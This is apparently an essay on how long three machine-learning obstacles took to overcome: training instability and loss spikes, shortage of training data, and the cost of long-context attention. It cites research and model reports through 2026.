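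Suppose two tokens score 2 and 1. Softmax gives them 73% and 27%. If training makes the scores ten times larger, 20 and 10, the first token gets 99.995%. The slope of softmax for two tokens is p(1 − p), where p is one token's share, so it falls from about 0.2 to less than 0.0001. The layer then puts nearly all its weight on one token and gets almost no gradient that could change this. With two tokens, softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the scores, so this is the same saturation problem that sigmoid networks had.

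Scores can also grow quickly, because training changes the weights that produce both the query and the key. If both double in size, the score quadruples. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues had this problem in 2023 while training an image model with 22 billion weights. They fixed it with query-key normalization, which rescales every query and key to a standard size before the layer multiplies them.

Very few researchers could afford to study a failure that appeared only at that size. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced it in small models by raising the learning rate. Without query-key normalization, training broke down at lower learning rates as models got bigger. With it, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained well at a learning rate of 0.3, which is far higher than usual. They also reproduced a failure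 first seen in PaLM, in which the model's output scores drift far from zero towards the end of training. PaLM's remedy, a small penalty on that drift, worked in the small models too.

Wortsman and colleagues also used the growth of attention scores in smaller models to predict that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained the larger model and found that it did. This is good evidence that the explanation is right, but only for part of the problem. They note that they studied slow divergence, in which the loss gradually gets worse, and not sudden spikes.

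Query-key normalization also didn't work with every later design. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, wanted to use a newer optimizer called Muon because models trained with it learn more from each token. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that attention scores grew out of control more often with Muon than with the usual optimizer, AdamW, and passed 1,000 in a test model with 53 billion weights. Moonshot couldn't use the normalization because Kimi K2's memory-saving form of attention never computes the keys in full when the model is in use.

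Moonshot's method, QK-Clip, changes the weights instead. After each training step, it finds the largest score S in each attention head (one of several sets of queries and keys in a layer). If S is above a limit of 100, it multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(100/S). For example, if S is 400, QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, which brings the largest score back to 100. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. The largest scores stayed at the limit early on and fell on their own after about 30% of the run.

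### Instability in 2026

July 2025 would be a good end date if every large run since then had gone as smoothly, but the evidence is mixed. Most of it comes from developers who release their models openly, because the companies with the strongest models now publish little about how their training went.

In March 2025, a few months before Kimi K2, *Every FLOP Counts* reported that spikes were hard to eliminate completely. Narrow spikes, lasting a few steps, did little harm, but a wide one could push a model's test results close to random guessing. The team skipped the affected updates and put the data back into later batches. *Step 3.5 Flash*, from February 2026, reports only one isolated spike in a whole run. Its developers kept the run stable through constant monitoring, which also caught rounding problems in Muon and parts of the network that had stopped contributing.

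DeepSeek's V4, from April 2026, also had loss spikes during training. Like Kimi K2, it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many smaller sub-networks, or experts. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) describes a vicious circle in which unusually large values in the experts set off spikes and the choice of experts makes those values larger still. One remedy is to choose the experts with slightly older weights, which takes about 20% more time, so DeepSeek turns it on only after detecting a spike. Another caps the large values. DeepSeek admits that it can't yet explain in theory why these measures work, according to *DeepSeek V4*, a separate set of notes on the model.

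The fullest record comes from the K2 team (no connection with Kimi K2) at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which trained six models and released the training logs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the team had to return the largest model, with 375 billion weights, to an earlier saved copy 40 times. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted from just before the jump, and the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Going back a further 3,500 steps got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a little later. An automatic monitor then restarted the run from one saved copy more than forty times before engineers stepped in.

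Even so, instability slowed this run more than it limited the result. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 of 450,000 steps, about 1%, and the finished model was competitive with other open models of its size. Size doesn't fully explain the instability, since the model with 32 billion weights was mostly stable while the one with 7 billion needed 43 rollbacks. The team suspects that spikes continued late into training because it kept the learning rate at its peak throughout, instead of lowering it gradually as it had for an earlier model.

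The 2022 remedies mostly treated symptoms. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tried skipping the batches that triggered sudden spikes and found that this only postponed the next ones. Their main result is about a slower failure, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates permanently. The usual optimizer makes a model's output scores drift upwards or downwards together. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But many training runs store numbers in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, which can distinguish 3.1 from 3.2 but rounds both 1003.1 and 1003.2 to 1004. Once the scores have drifted far enough, rounding erases the differences between them. The failures went away when Chen and colleagues computed the output layer with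 32-bit numbers or trained it with a simpler optimizer.

That explains one kind of failure in models of up to about a billion weights. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several proposed mechanisms for the sudden loss spikes in the largest runs and calls the question open. One of these mechanisms can be shown with only two weights. Let the loss be (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, which is zero wherever the weights multiply to 1. The curvature at those points is w₁² + w₂², and training is unstable when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the point (1, 1) is stable because the product is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. At (5, 0.2) the product is about 2.5, so each step overshoots and makes a small error about 1.5 times larger, with the sign reversed. The loss shoots up until the weights land somewhere flatter. The error grows because factors multiply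 across training steps, much as gradients vanish or explode because factors multiply across layers.

Exploding signals have also come back in newer recurrent layers. *KDA+* (2026) compares several ways to keep any step from enlarging the layer's internal memory, which amounts to keeping the factor from 1991 at or below 1.

There is much less public evidence on reinforcement learning. The clearest example is also from the K2 team, whose smallest model, with 0.9 billion weights, suffered entropy collapse when it trained on mathematics. Its answers became so uniform that it no longer produced alternatives, so training couldn't find and reward better ones. The team got around this by alternating between mathematics and coding. We can't tell from one small model whether the largest reinforcement learning runs have the same problem.

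How long the obstacle has lasted depends, again, on the standard:

- If unfinished runs are what counts, it never lasted at all, because Google and Meta both completed their models in 2022 by restarting.
- From OPT's publication in May 2022 to Kimi K2's in July 2025 is three years and two months, if one very large run without a spike is enough.
- If stable runs have to be routine, the obstacle was still open in November 2026, after four and a half years.

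Three years is probably the fairest figure to use in the base rate. A team with the right safeguards can now train a trillion-parameter model without interruptions, and teams that still have interruptions finish training anyway. But the problem should be listed as "reduced" rather than "solved", because new optimizers and layer types keep bringing it back.

### What differed between the two cases

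Researchers had an essentially correct explanation of vanishing gradients in 1991, before they had a practical way to keep the factors near 1 throughout training in a large network. For loss spikes, they found a crude remedy first, and the explanation is still incomplete. Vanishing gradients were better explained but remained an obstacle far longer, so explaining an obstacle does not necessarily mean that a solution will soon follow.

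Money is probably a large part of the reason. Nobody lost much in 1991 when a deep network failed to learn, and anyone who needed results could use a shallow network or a different method. Meta trained OPT on 992 GPUs, so at an assumed $2 per GPU per hour, a lost day would have cost about $48,000. Later runs have used far more GPUs. Companies that want the largest possible model can't simply switch methods, so they have a strong reason to fix whatever stops the run.

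More people were also working on the problem. Hochreiter wrote his thesis alone as a student. The LSTM paper had two authors, the residual network paper four, the paper by Wortsman and colleagues 16 and the OPT paper 19. Author counts are a crude measure, since most of OPT's authors worked on other parts of the model, but several companies now run into the same failures within months of each other and publish what they did.

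It is harder to tell how the cost of testing affected the time each problem took to solve. Vanishing gradients occur in networks small enough to train on a 1990s computer, while loss spikes first got attention in training runs that only a few companies could afford. Yet vanishing gradients took longer to solve. Small tests could show only that a deep network had learned something, and showing that depth was worthwhile required large image datasets and much faster chips.

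For loss spikes, Wortsman and colleagues made it possible to run some of the tests with little compute, and Chen and colleagues could study late failures in models with as few as 28 million weights. But some problems don't appear in small models. *QK-Clip*, an explanation of Moonshot's method, notes that attention scores in a model with 16 billion weights peaked at only 120 and then fell without intervention. Moonshot saw them pass 1,000 in the model with 53 billion, so a team that had stopped at 16 billion could easily have concluded that there was nothing to fix.

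## Shortage of training data

The large image datasets that finally made deep networks worthwhile were expensive because people had to label each picture. For years, researchers who complained about a lack of data usually meant a shortage of labelled examples. Since 2022 they have mostly meant that language models may run out of human-written text to learn from. Researchers forecast the text shortage before it had slowed anyone down, so it is hard to say when it began, let alone whether it has ended.

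### From hand labels to free ones

To train a network to recognise dogs in the ordinary way, a developer needs photographs that somebody has labelled "dog" or "not dog". In the 2000s most labelled collections had at most tens of thousands of images. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published ImageNet, which already had 3.2 million. They gathered pictures from the web and paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to check them. In 2012 AlexNet was trained on about 1.2 million of ImageNet's pictures.

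ImageNet provided a large number of labeled images but did not make labeling cheaper. Each new subject, such as chest X-rays or legal contracts, needed its own dataset, and often experts to label it.

Training a network to predict the next word requires no human labelling because the text already contains the answers. In "The kettle is boiling over", the network is given "The kettle is" and has to predict "boiling". If it gives "boiling" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. A passage of 1,000 tokens provides 999 of these exercises. Grammar, facts and the direction of an argument all help predict the next word, so a network that trains on enough text learns some of each.

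In 2018, OpenAI's GPT-1 and Google's BERT (which fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one) showed that a network trained on plain text needs comparatively few labelled examples to learn a particular task. By 2020, GPT-3 could often do a task given only a handful of examples in the prompt. That year, image networks also came to need fewer labels. SimCLR, a Google method, makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and trains a network to match copies of the same photograph. With labels for only 1% of ImageNet's training images, a network trained this way outperformed AlexNet, which had used all the labels.

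Developers still pay for some labels. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at around $150 an hour, to build financial models as training examples, according to *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. These examples are expensive for the same reason ImageNet's labels were, but they only add to what a model has already learned from unlabelled text.

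### Forecasting the end of human text

In 2022 DeepMind trained a language model called Chinchilla. It had 70 billion weights and outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, for a similar amount of compute. Chinchilla had simply trained on four times as much text. DeepMind also published a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

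L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model could avoid, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. For a given amount of compute, loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per weight. Training takes about 6ND calculations, so at that ratio four times the compute calls for twice the text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute used for pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from text) grows fourfold each year, while text on the web grows by 3%.

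In July 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist estimated in *Chinchilla's wild implications* that there was only enough good text for a model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. A few months later, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast when the data would run out. The team was working with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and included Besiroglu, later of Mechanize.

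They projected demand in two ways. One was to extend the historical trend, in which language datasets doubled about every 16 months. The other was to project how much compute developers would have and use the scaling law to calculate how much text that compute would require. To estimate the supply of high-quality text, they counted books, scientific papers and public code, assumed that these make up 30 to 50% of a good dataset, and scaled up. This gave about 9 trillion words, growing by 4 or 5% a year.

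The largest datasets already had about 2 trillion words. If they doubled every 16 months, they would reach 9 trillion in just under three years. The full model gave slightly earlier dates, with both methods producing a median in 2024 and a 90% range that ended during 2025. Villalobos and colleagues therefore predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

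They were much less confident that this would matter. *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), their summary for Epoch's website, gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They expected developers to find ways to use data better, because nobody had yet needed to try very hard.

In June 2024 Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in a revision of *Will we run out of data?*, moved the date. They now put the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens and expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The internet had not grown thirtyfold in two years. Epoch AI explains that the old estimate was about 10 trillion tokens, and that two findings had raised it:

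- Carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and papers do, which made the stock about five times larger.
- A model can read the same text several times without much harm, which made it another two to five times larger.

Multiplying these gives 100 to 250 trillion tokens, close to the new central estimate. The 90% interval is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The date also depends on how many tokens developers use per weight. If they keep to 20, the stock is enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ calculations, which Epoch AI expected in 2028. But companies often use far more, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per weight. At five times the 20-token ratio, the stock would last until 2027, and at a hundred times, only until 2025.

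Progress wouldn't stop as soon as developers had used all the text. They could keep making models larger on the same data, which Epoch thought could be equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off. But Besiroglu told Fortune (2024) that there was "a serious bottleneck here".

Whether the text has run out is disputed. In January 2025 Elon Musk said that AI training had exhausted human knowledge "basically last year", according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. That would make the 2022 forecast almost exactly right. But Kimi K2 was trained in 2025 on 15.5 trillion tokens, only about a twentieth of Epoch's revised estimate of the stock, and the companies with the strongest models don't say how much text they use. Some developers are looking hard for more. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reported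 in July 2026 that AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million, in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*.

### Reading the same text again

Epoch took its evidence on repetition from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, some for up to 1,500 passes over the same text. In the clearest comparison, they trained one model with 8.7 billion weights on a single pass over 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

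They also fitted a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth. If U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of extra passes after the first, then

effective tokens = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

Four passes over the same text (R = 3) are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much text, almost as good as four times as much new text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to only about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

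Muennighoff and colleagues also found that developers could replace up to half the text with computer code without hurting performance on language tasks. Doubling a dataset with code and then training on it four times therefore gives eight times as many training tokens. Filtering improved scores when they kept only the quarter of the text that another model predicted best and repeated it to replace what they had removed. Removing duplicated passages didn't help.

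The formula is too generous at the high end, because it assumes that extra passes can never do harm. Kim and colleagues found that a model's loss on new text eventually rises as it memorizes its training data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with single-pass runs on the same text, and in about a quarter of the comparisons the repeated run ended up worse. A second pass was still worth 87 to 102% as much as new text. They define a critical number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones:

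critical passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per weight)^0.24

That is about 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per weight and about 10.6 at 300.

In the forecasts, models keep growing while the amount of text stays the same, and repeating text helps less under those conditions. Chai and Xiong found that with a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, conclude that the four-pass rule suits models of around 3 billion weights and that larger ones should repeat data less. If this pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger, Epoch's two- to fivefold allowance for repetition was too high.

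But it may not hold, because Qin and colleagues tested nothing larger than 600 million weights, and they and Chai and Xiong disagree about whether having more text per weight makes repetition more or less useful. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to method: they measured the value of a repeat directly, whereas Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted curve, where a tiny error in the loss can cause a large error in the estimate.

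### Text written by models

Another way to get more text is to have a language model write it. The method that takes the least compute is paraphrasing, in which a model rewrites a web page, for example as a list of questions and answers. Qin and colleagues cite one study in which rephrased web pages made training about three times faster, and another in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made it five to ten times faster.

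Faster training doesn't necessarily improve the best performance a model can reach with a given body of text. When Qin and colleagues measured that performance, the benefit of adding paraphrases levelled off, and they estimate that it disappears for models with 7 billion weights or more. This result is weaker than it sounds because their paraphrases came from a model with only 1.7 billion weights. A larger model probably had little to learn from them, and a company could use a far better model to write paraphrases.

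Models trained on other models' output may get steadily worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this "model collapse" in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated this over several generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

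When each model learns from text written by the previous one, rare material disappears first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text, and each model writes 1,000 words for the next. The chance that the word never appears in the first model's output is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a successor that only counts words will give it a probability of zero and never write it. Real language models are more sophisticated, but they lose unusual material in a similar way, and each generation starts from what the previous one kept.

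Developers can keep the original text, though. Even in Shumailov's experiments, performance declined only slightly when 10% of it was kept in each generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that collapse comes from replacing old data with new, whereas in practice people add new data to old. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation's data is instead added to the earlier data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) its first-generation value.

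In May 2026, the physicist Yasser Roudi and colleagues showed that a single real data point can prevent collapse even if all the other data is synthetic, according to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*. They proved this for simple distributions such as the bell curve, and it would be surprising if one sentence could prevent collapse in a language model. But nobody has seen collapse in a deployed system. The risk of collapse is therefore a good reason to keep human text, but it is only weak evidence that synthetic text will fail.

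### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning, the response to the data shortage that mattered most to the leading systems, needs very little new text. OpenAI used it to train o1, its first reasoning model, released in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained a similar model, R1.

The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a numerical answer or coding tasks with tests. The model tries each problem several times. Suppose it solves one in four of 16 attempts. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below, so training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The model generates the training text, and the program labels it.

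DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which used this method without any human examples of reasoning, improved its score from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students. Training on the same text a few more times has never produced nearly as large a gain. With this method, models can also learn solutions that no person has written down.

R1-Zero's training method still depends on human text, because it started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If that model had failed all 16 attempts at a problem, every score would have equalled the average and it would have learned nothing from that problem. DQN had the same difficulty with Montezuma's Revenge. The model also learns little from each attempt because, as Forethought notes, it may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it receives a single reward. Many kinds of work also have no automatic checker. A program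 can test whether code runs, but it can't easily test whether a legal strategy was wise or a research question was worth asking.

### Limited data and unlimited compute

Since 2025, some researchers have studied how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text if compute is unlimited. Kim and colleagues at Stanford tried this with only 200 million tokens. Ordinary training soon reached its limit, because training for more passes over the text or adding more weights eventually made the model worse.

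Kim and colleagues raised the limit with two old techniques. One was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step so that the network can't easily memorize odd details. The best setting was up to 30 times stronger than usual. The other was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the combination would need 5.17 times less data than the standard method to reach the same loss. Running eight models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single model trained to imitate all eight kept 83% of the benefit. In a more practical test, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text did better than a model trained the ordinary way on 73 billion.

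In March 2026, Q Labs's *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that an ensemble learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from a billion, a tenfold saving. Both experiments are tiny by industry standards. Kimi K2 was trained on about 77,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used, and nobody has published a test of these methods near that scale. If even a fivefold saving held there, it would matter as much as Epoch's whole correction for filtered web text.

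Researchers still seem to think training data is in short supply. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (October 2025) describes data as "the true limiting factor" in the long run, especially for good code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English.

### Where data could still run short

Forethought's September 2026 analysis divides data shortages into three kinds. A developer may need more of the same data (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality), or examples of skills missing from the data (coverage). The analysis concludes that the first two already reduce what developers gain from larger pre-training runs, and that poor coverage could delay the automation of AI research. For example, there is plenty of code to learn from but very little record of how good researchers decide what to try next.

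The analysis mainly concerns what would happen afterwards, in a "software intelligence explosion", where AI rapidly improves AI software while the supply of chips stays about the same. Forethought argues that the quantity of data would hardly matter then, because better software gets the same ability from less compute and data, but that quality and coverage would cause delays. Companies can now buy examples from human experts, but a system better than every expert would have to produce its own. And when AI invents a new technique, there won't be millions of blog posts and code samples to learn it from, as there are for the transformer.

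Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without stopping it from speeding up. Suppose the first stage would take four months and the second would take one. If the lack of data made each take 50% longer, they would take six months and six weeks, so the second stage would still be much shorter. Overall, Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time.

This assumes that the delay is about the same proportion at every stage, which no experiment has shown. Each new technique could take AI further from anything people have written about, in which case the delay would grow until models learned to manage with less data. The claim about quantity also has a weakness, which Forethought partly concedes. Much of the measured progress in software may have come from better data, in which case extending the software trend assumes that data will keep improving too. It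 is also unclear how much less data language models now need for the same ability.

One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that AI may have to learn from as few examples as people do before the explosion can start, because judgement about new research has to come from a few recent results. Forethought has replied to a similar objection that humans would keep doing the parts of the work with little data, and that AI working alone could make up for its weakness there with constant checking and far more thinking time. That is plausible, but it means the shortage would persist well into the period when AI does most of the research.

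### Postponed, bypassed, and not solved

Researchers worked around the shortage of labels without solving it, and labelling a million X-rays by hand is still slow and expensive. The shortage stopped limiting the leading language systems in 2018, nine years after ImageNet, and the leading methods for images in about 2020, eleven years after ImageNet.

The text shortage is not solved either. According to Forethought, it was still reducing the gains from pre-training in September 2026. Filtering and repetition postponed the shortage by making more of the existing text usable, and Epoch moved its expected date for it from 2024 to 2028. Reinforcement learning then bypassed it in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Forethought judges that the lack of good text held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

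| Obstacle and standard | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few labels, bypass counts | ImageNet (2009) | GPT-1 and BERT (2018), or SimCLR (2020) | 9 or 11 years |
| Too little text, bypass counts | *Chinchilla's wild implications* (July 2022) | o1 (September 2024) | About 2 years |
| Too little text, only a solution counts | The same | Still open (September 2026) | At least 4 years |

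Two years is the fairer figure for forecasting the general pace of AI, because the relevant test is whether the leading systems kept improving. Forecasts of AI's progress in law or management should treat the shortage as unsolved, because the way around it depends on automatic checking.

Comparing the two years for text with the 24 years for vanishing gradients may still be misleading. The count for vanishing gradients starts when Hochreiter explained a failure that had already defeated researchers for years, while the count for text starts with a prediction. If the count for text started when the shortage first held back progress, perhaps in 2025, the duration would be zero, because o1 was already out. Advance warning gave developers time to prepare, so a base rate should separate obstacles that people forecast from those they ran into.

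## Reading and reasoning over long inputs

Researchers use the term "long context" for several obstacles that arise when people give a model a lot of text at once. Suppose a lawyer gives a language model a small company's emails for the year. The model has to accept them all in one go. To answer who approved a certain payment, it has to find one email among thousands. To answer which payments nobody approved, it has to match every payment against every approval, because no single email contains the answer.

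By early 2024 a leading model could accept a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. By September 2026 at least one model could find almost anything in an input of that size. In June 2026 models were still unreliable at reasoning over many parts of such an input.

### A sentence in a thousand numbers

Length first became a problem in machine translation. In the translation networks of 2014, an encoder read the sentence word by word and turned it into a fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and a decoder wrote the translation from that vector alone. In one such network, the vector had 1,000 numbers whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

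A network like this may "sacrifice" some topics in a sentence to remember others, according to *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014). One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The network translated the first half correctly, but its French version ended by referring to somebody's state of health instead of the doctor's job. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) put the limit at about 20 words and avoided it by splitting long sentences into clauses and translating each separately.

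Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, blamed the fixed-length vector and removed it. Their encoder keeps a separate vector h for every word of the source sentence. Before the decoder writes each new word, it takes a weighted average of them:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

In the original form of attention, the weights α come from a softmax, and the network learns to put most of the weight on the words it needs. When it translated "European Economic Area", it put most of the weight on "Area" to produce "zone" and then moved back to the other two words.

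Attention raised translation scores from 17.82 to 26.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Even an attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, better than the old design trained on sentences of up to 50. With attention, quality no longer fell on sentences of 50 words or more, and *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) found no decline beyond 70.

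Researchers therefore described this obstacle and published a remedy for it in the same month, September 2014. But neural networks didn't yet lead the field. Bahdanau and colleagues' best network scored 28.45 on the same test, below the 33.30 of a conventional phrase-based system, mainly because the network couldn't handle rare words. Google began moving Translate to a network with attention in September 2016, so two years is a fairer estimate of how long the obstacle took to solve.

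### The cost of comparing every pair

The 2014 network still read its input one word at a time. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed this constraint in *Attention Is All You Need* by introducing the transformer, in which only attention carries information between words. Attention connects any two tokens in one step, so gradients don't have to pass back through the whole sequence as they do in a recurrent network. A chip can also process all the positions at once during training.

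The drawback is that the layer compares every token with every other. An input of 2,048 tokens has about 4.2 million pairs. An input of a million tokens is about 488 times as long but has a trillion pairs, about 238,000 times as many.

The total cost rises less steeply, because much of a transformer's work deals with each token separately. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives one term that grows with the square of the length n and another that grows in step with it. For a whole layer of a standard transformer, with d numbers to represent each token, the count of additions and multiplications is roughly:

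4n²d + 24nd²

GPT-3 had a d of 12,288 and took in 2,048 tokens. At that length, comparing pairs of tokens was about 3% of the computation in a layer. At a million tokens it would be about 93%, and the whole layer would need about 7,000 times as much computation. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that very long inputs would require a lot of computation, and suggested comparing each token only with its neighbours. But comparing pairs remained a small part of the computation for years, so measuring the time to a solution from 2017 includes a period when the obstacle wasn't holding much back.

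Memory was also a problem. If a program stores each score in two bytes, a trillion scores take up two terabytes for every attention head, but a good data-centre GPU in 2022 had 80 gigabytes of memory.

### Making long inputs affordable

The first remedies skipped most of the comparisons. If each token is compared only with the 512 tokens before it, a million tokens need about 512 million comparisons instead of a trillion. But information then moves at most 512 tokens per layer, so even a hundred layers would carry it only about 51,000 tokens. OpenAI's Sparse Transformer (2019) therefore also compared each token with some that were farther back, and about a dozen rival designs appeared over the next two years.

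In November 2020 Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten of these designs on Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six tasks with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The best averaged 55.0%, barely above the 54.4% of an ordinary transformer. No design did better than guessing on the hardest task, Path-X, in which a network reads a picture of 16,384 pixels one pixel at a time and decides whether a dashed line joins two dots.

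A different kind of layer, S4, solved Path-X within a year. In 2023, Ido Amos and colleagues showed that ordinary transformers did about as well as S4 on the benchmark if they were first trained to predict missing parts of the benchmark's data. Much of their apparent inability to handle long inputs had come from starting with random weights.

Another group of researchers kept every comparison and changed how the chip carries them out. The output of attention is an average of values v, in which a token with score s gets a weight proportional to eˢ:

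output = (sum of eˢ × v) / (sum of eˢ)

A program can add to both sums one block of tokens at a time and divide at the end, so it never has to store the full table of scores. *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (2021) used this method to get exact results with very little memory, though the time still grew with the square of the length. In May 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, which also made attention faster. A GPU has a small, fast memory next to its processors and a much larger, slower one, and standard attention spends much of its time moving the table of scores between them. FlashAttention keeps each block in the fast memory until the work on that block is done. It made training GPT-2 up to three times as fast and enabled a transformer to score 61% on Path-X.

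FlashAttention still compares every pair, and for a while theory suggested that no method could avoid quadratic time. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that even approximate attention takes quadratic time unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Roughly, the hypothesis is that no method for solving a certain family of logic puzzles is much faster than trying every combination. In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The proof therefore no longer rules out faster attention, but the refutation doesn't provide a faster method.

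Handling word order in long inputs required a separate fix. Attention ignores word order, so a transformer needs a code for each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that their codes, built from sine waves, would also work on inputs longer than those in training, but in 2021 Ofir Press and colleagues found that they barely did. Many later models use rotary codes, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A model trained on only 2,048 positions has had no training on the angles for position 8,000 and can fail badly there. In June 2023 Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta addressed this by dividing the position numbers. Dividing by four, for example, gives token 8,000 the code for position 2,000, which is within the range used in training. With at most 1,000 extra training steps, they extended the input limit of Meta's LLaMA models from 2,048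 tokens to 32,768.

Finally, a transformer has to keep the keys and values of every token it has read. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that this memory grows with every token, whereas a recurrent network's stays the same size, so in practice developers have to set a maximum length. A model built like GPT-3 would need about 4.7 megabytes per token, or 4.7 terabytes for a million tokens. Newer models store much less. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, some layers of Google's open model Gemma 4 attend only to nearby text and others attend to all of it. The global layers have four key-value heads, compared with 16 in the local ones, and use the same numbers as both keys and values. Gemma 4 also has modified rotary codes, so it uses the remedies of both 2019 and 2023.

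### Up to a million tokens

Context windows grew very quickly and then stopped growing. GPT-3 had a 2,048-token window in May 2020. Anthropic raised Claude's window from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens in May 2023, and Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a million-token window, in February 2024. From GPT-3 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the window doubled nearly nine times in 45 months, or once every five months.

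Other companies took a year or more to follow. OpenAI offered a million-token context window with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, went back to a smaller window, and returned to a million tokens with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic began testing a million-token window with customers in August 2025 and made it generally available in March 2026.

If the context window had kept doubling every five months, it would have passed 90 million tokens by November 2026. Instead, it was still one million, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* and The News' *How Google Gemini 4 Argon transforms enterprise AI* and *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. Meta advertised up to ten million tokens for Llama 4 in 2025, but according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model*, the model ignored too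 much of a long input to be useful on complex tasks.

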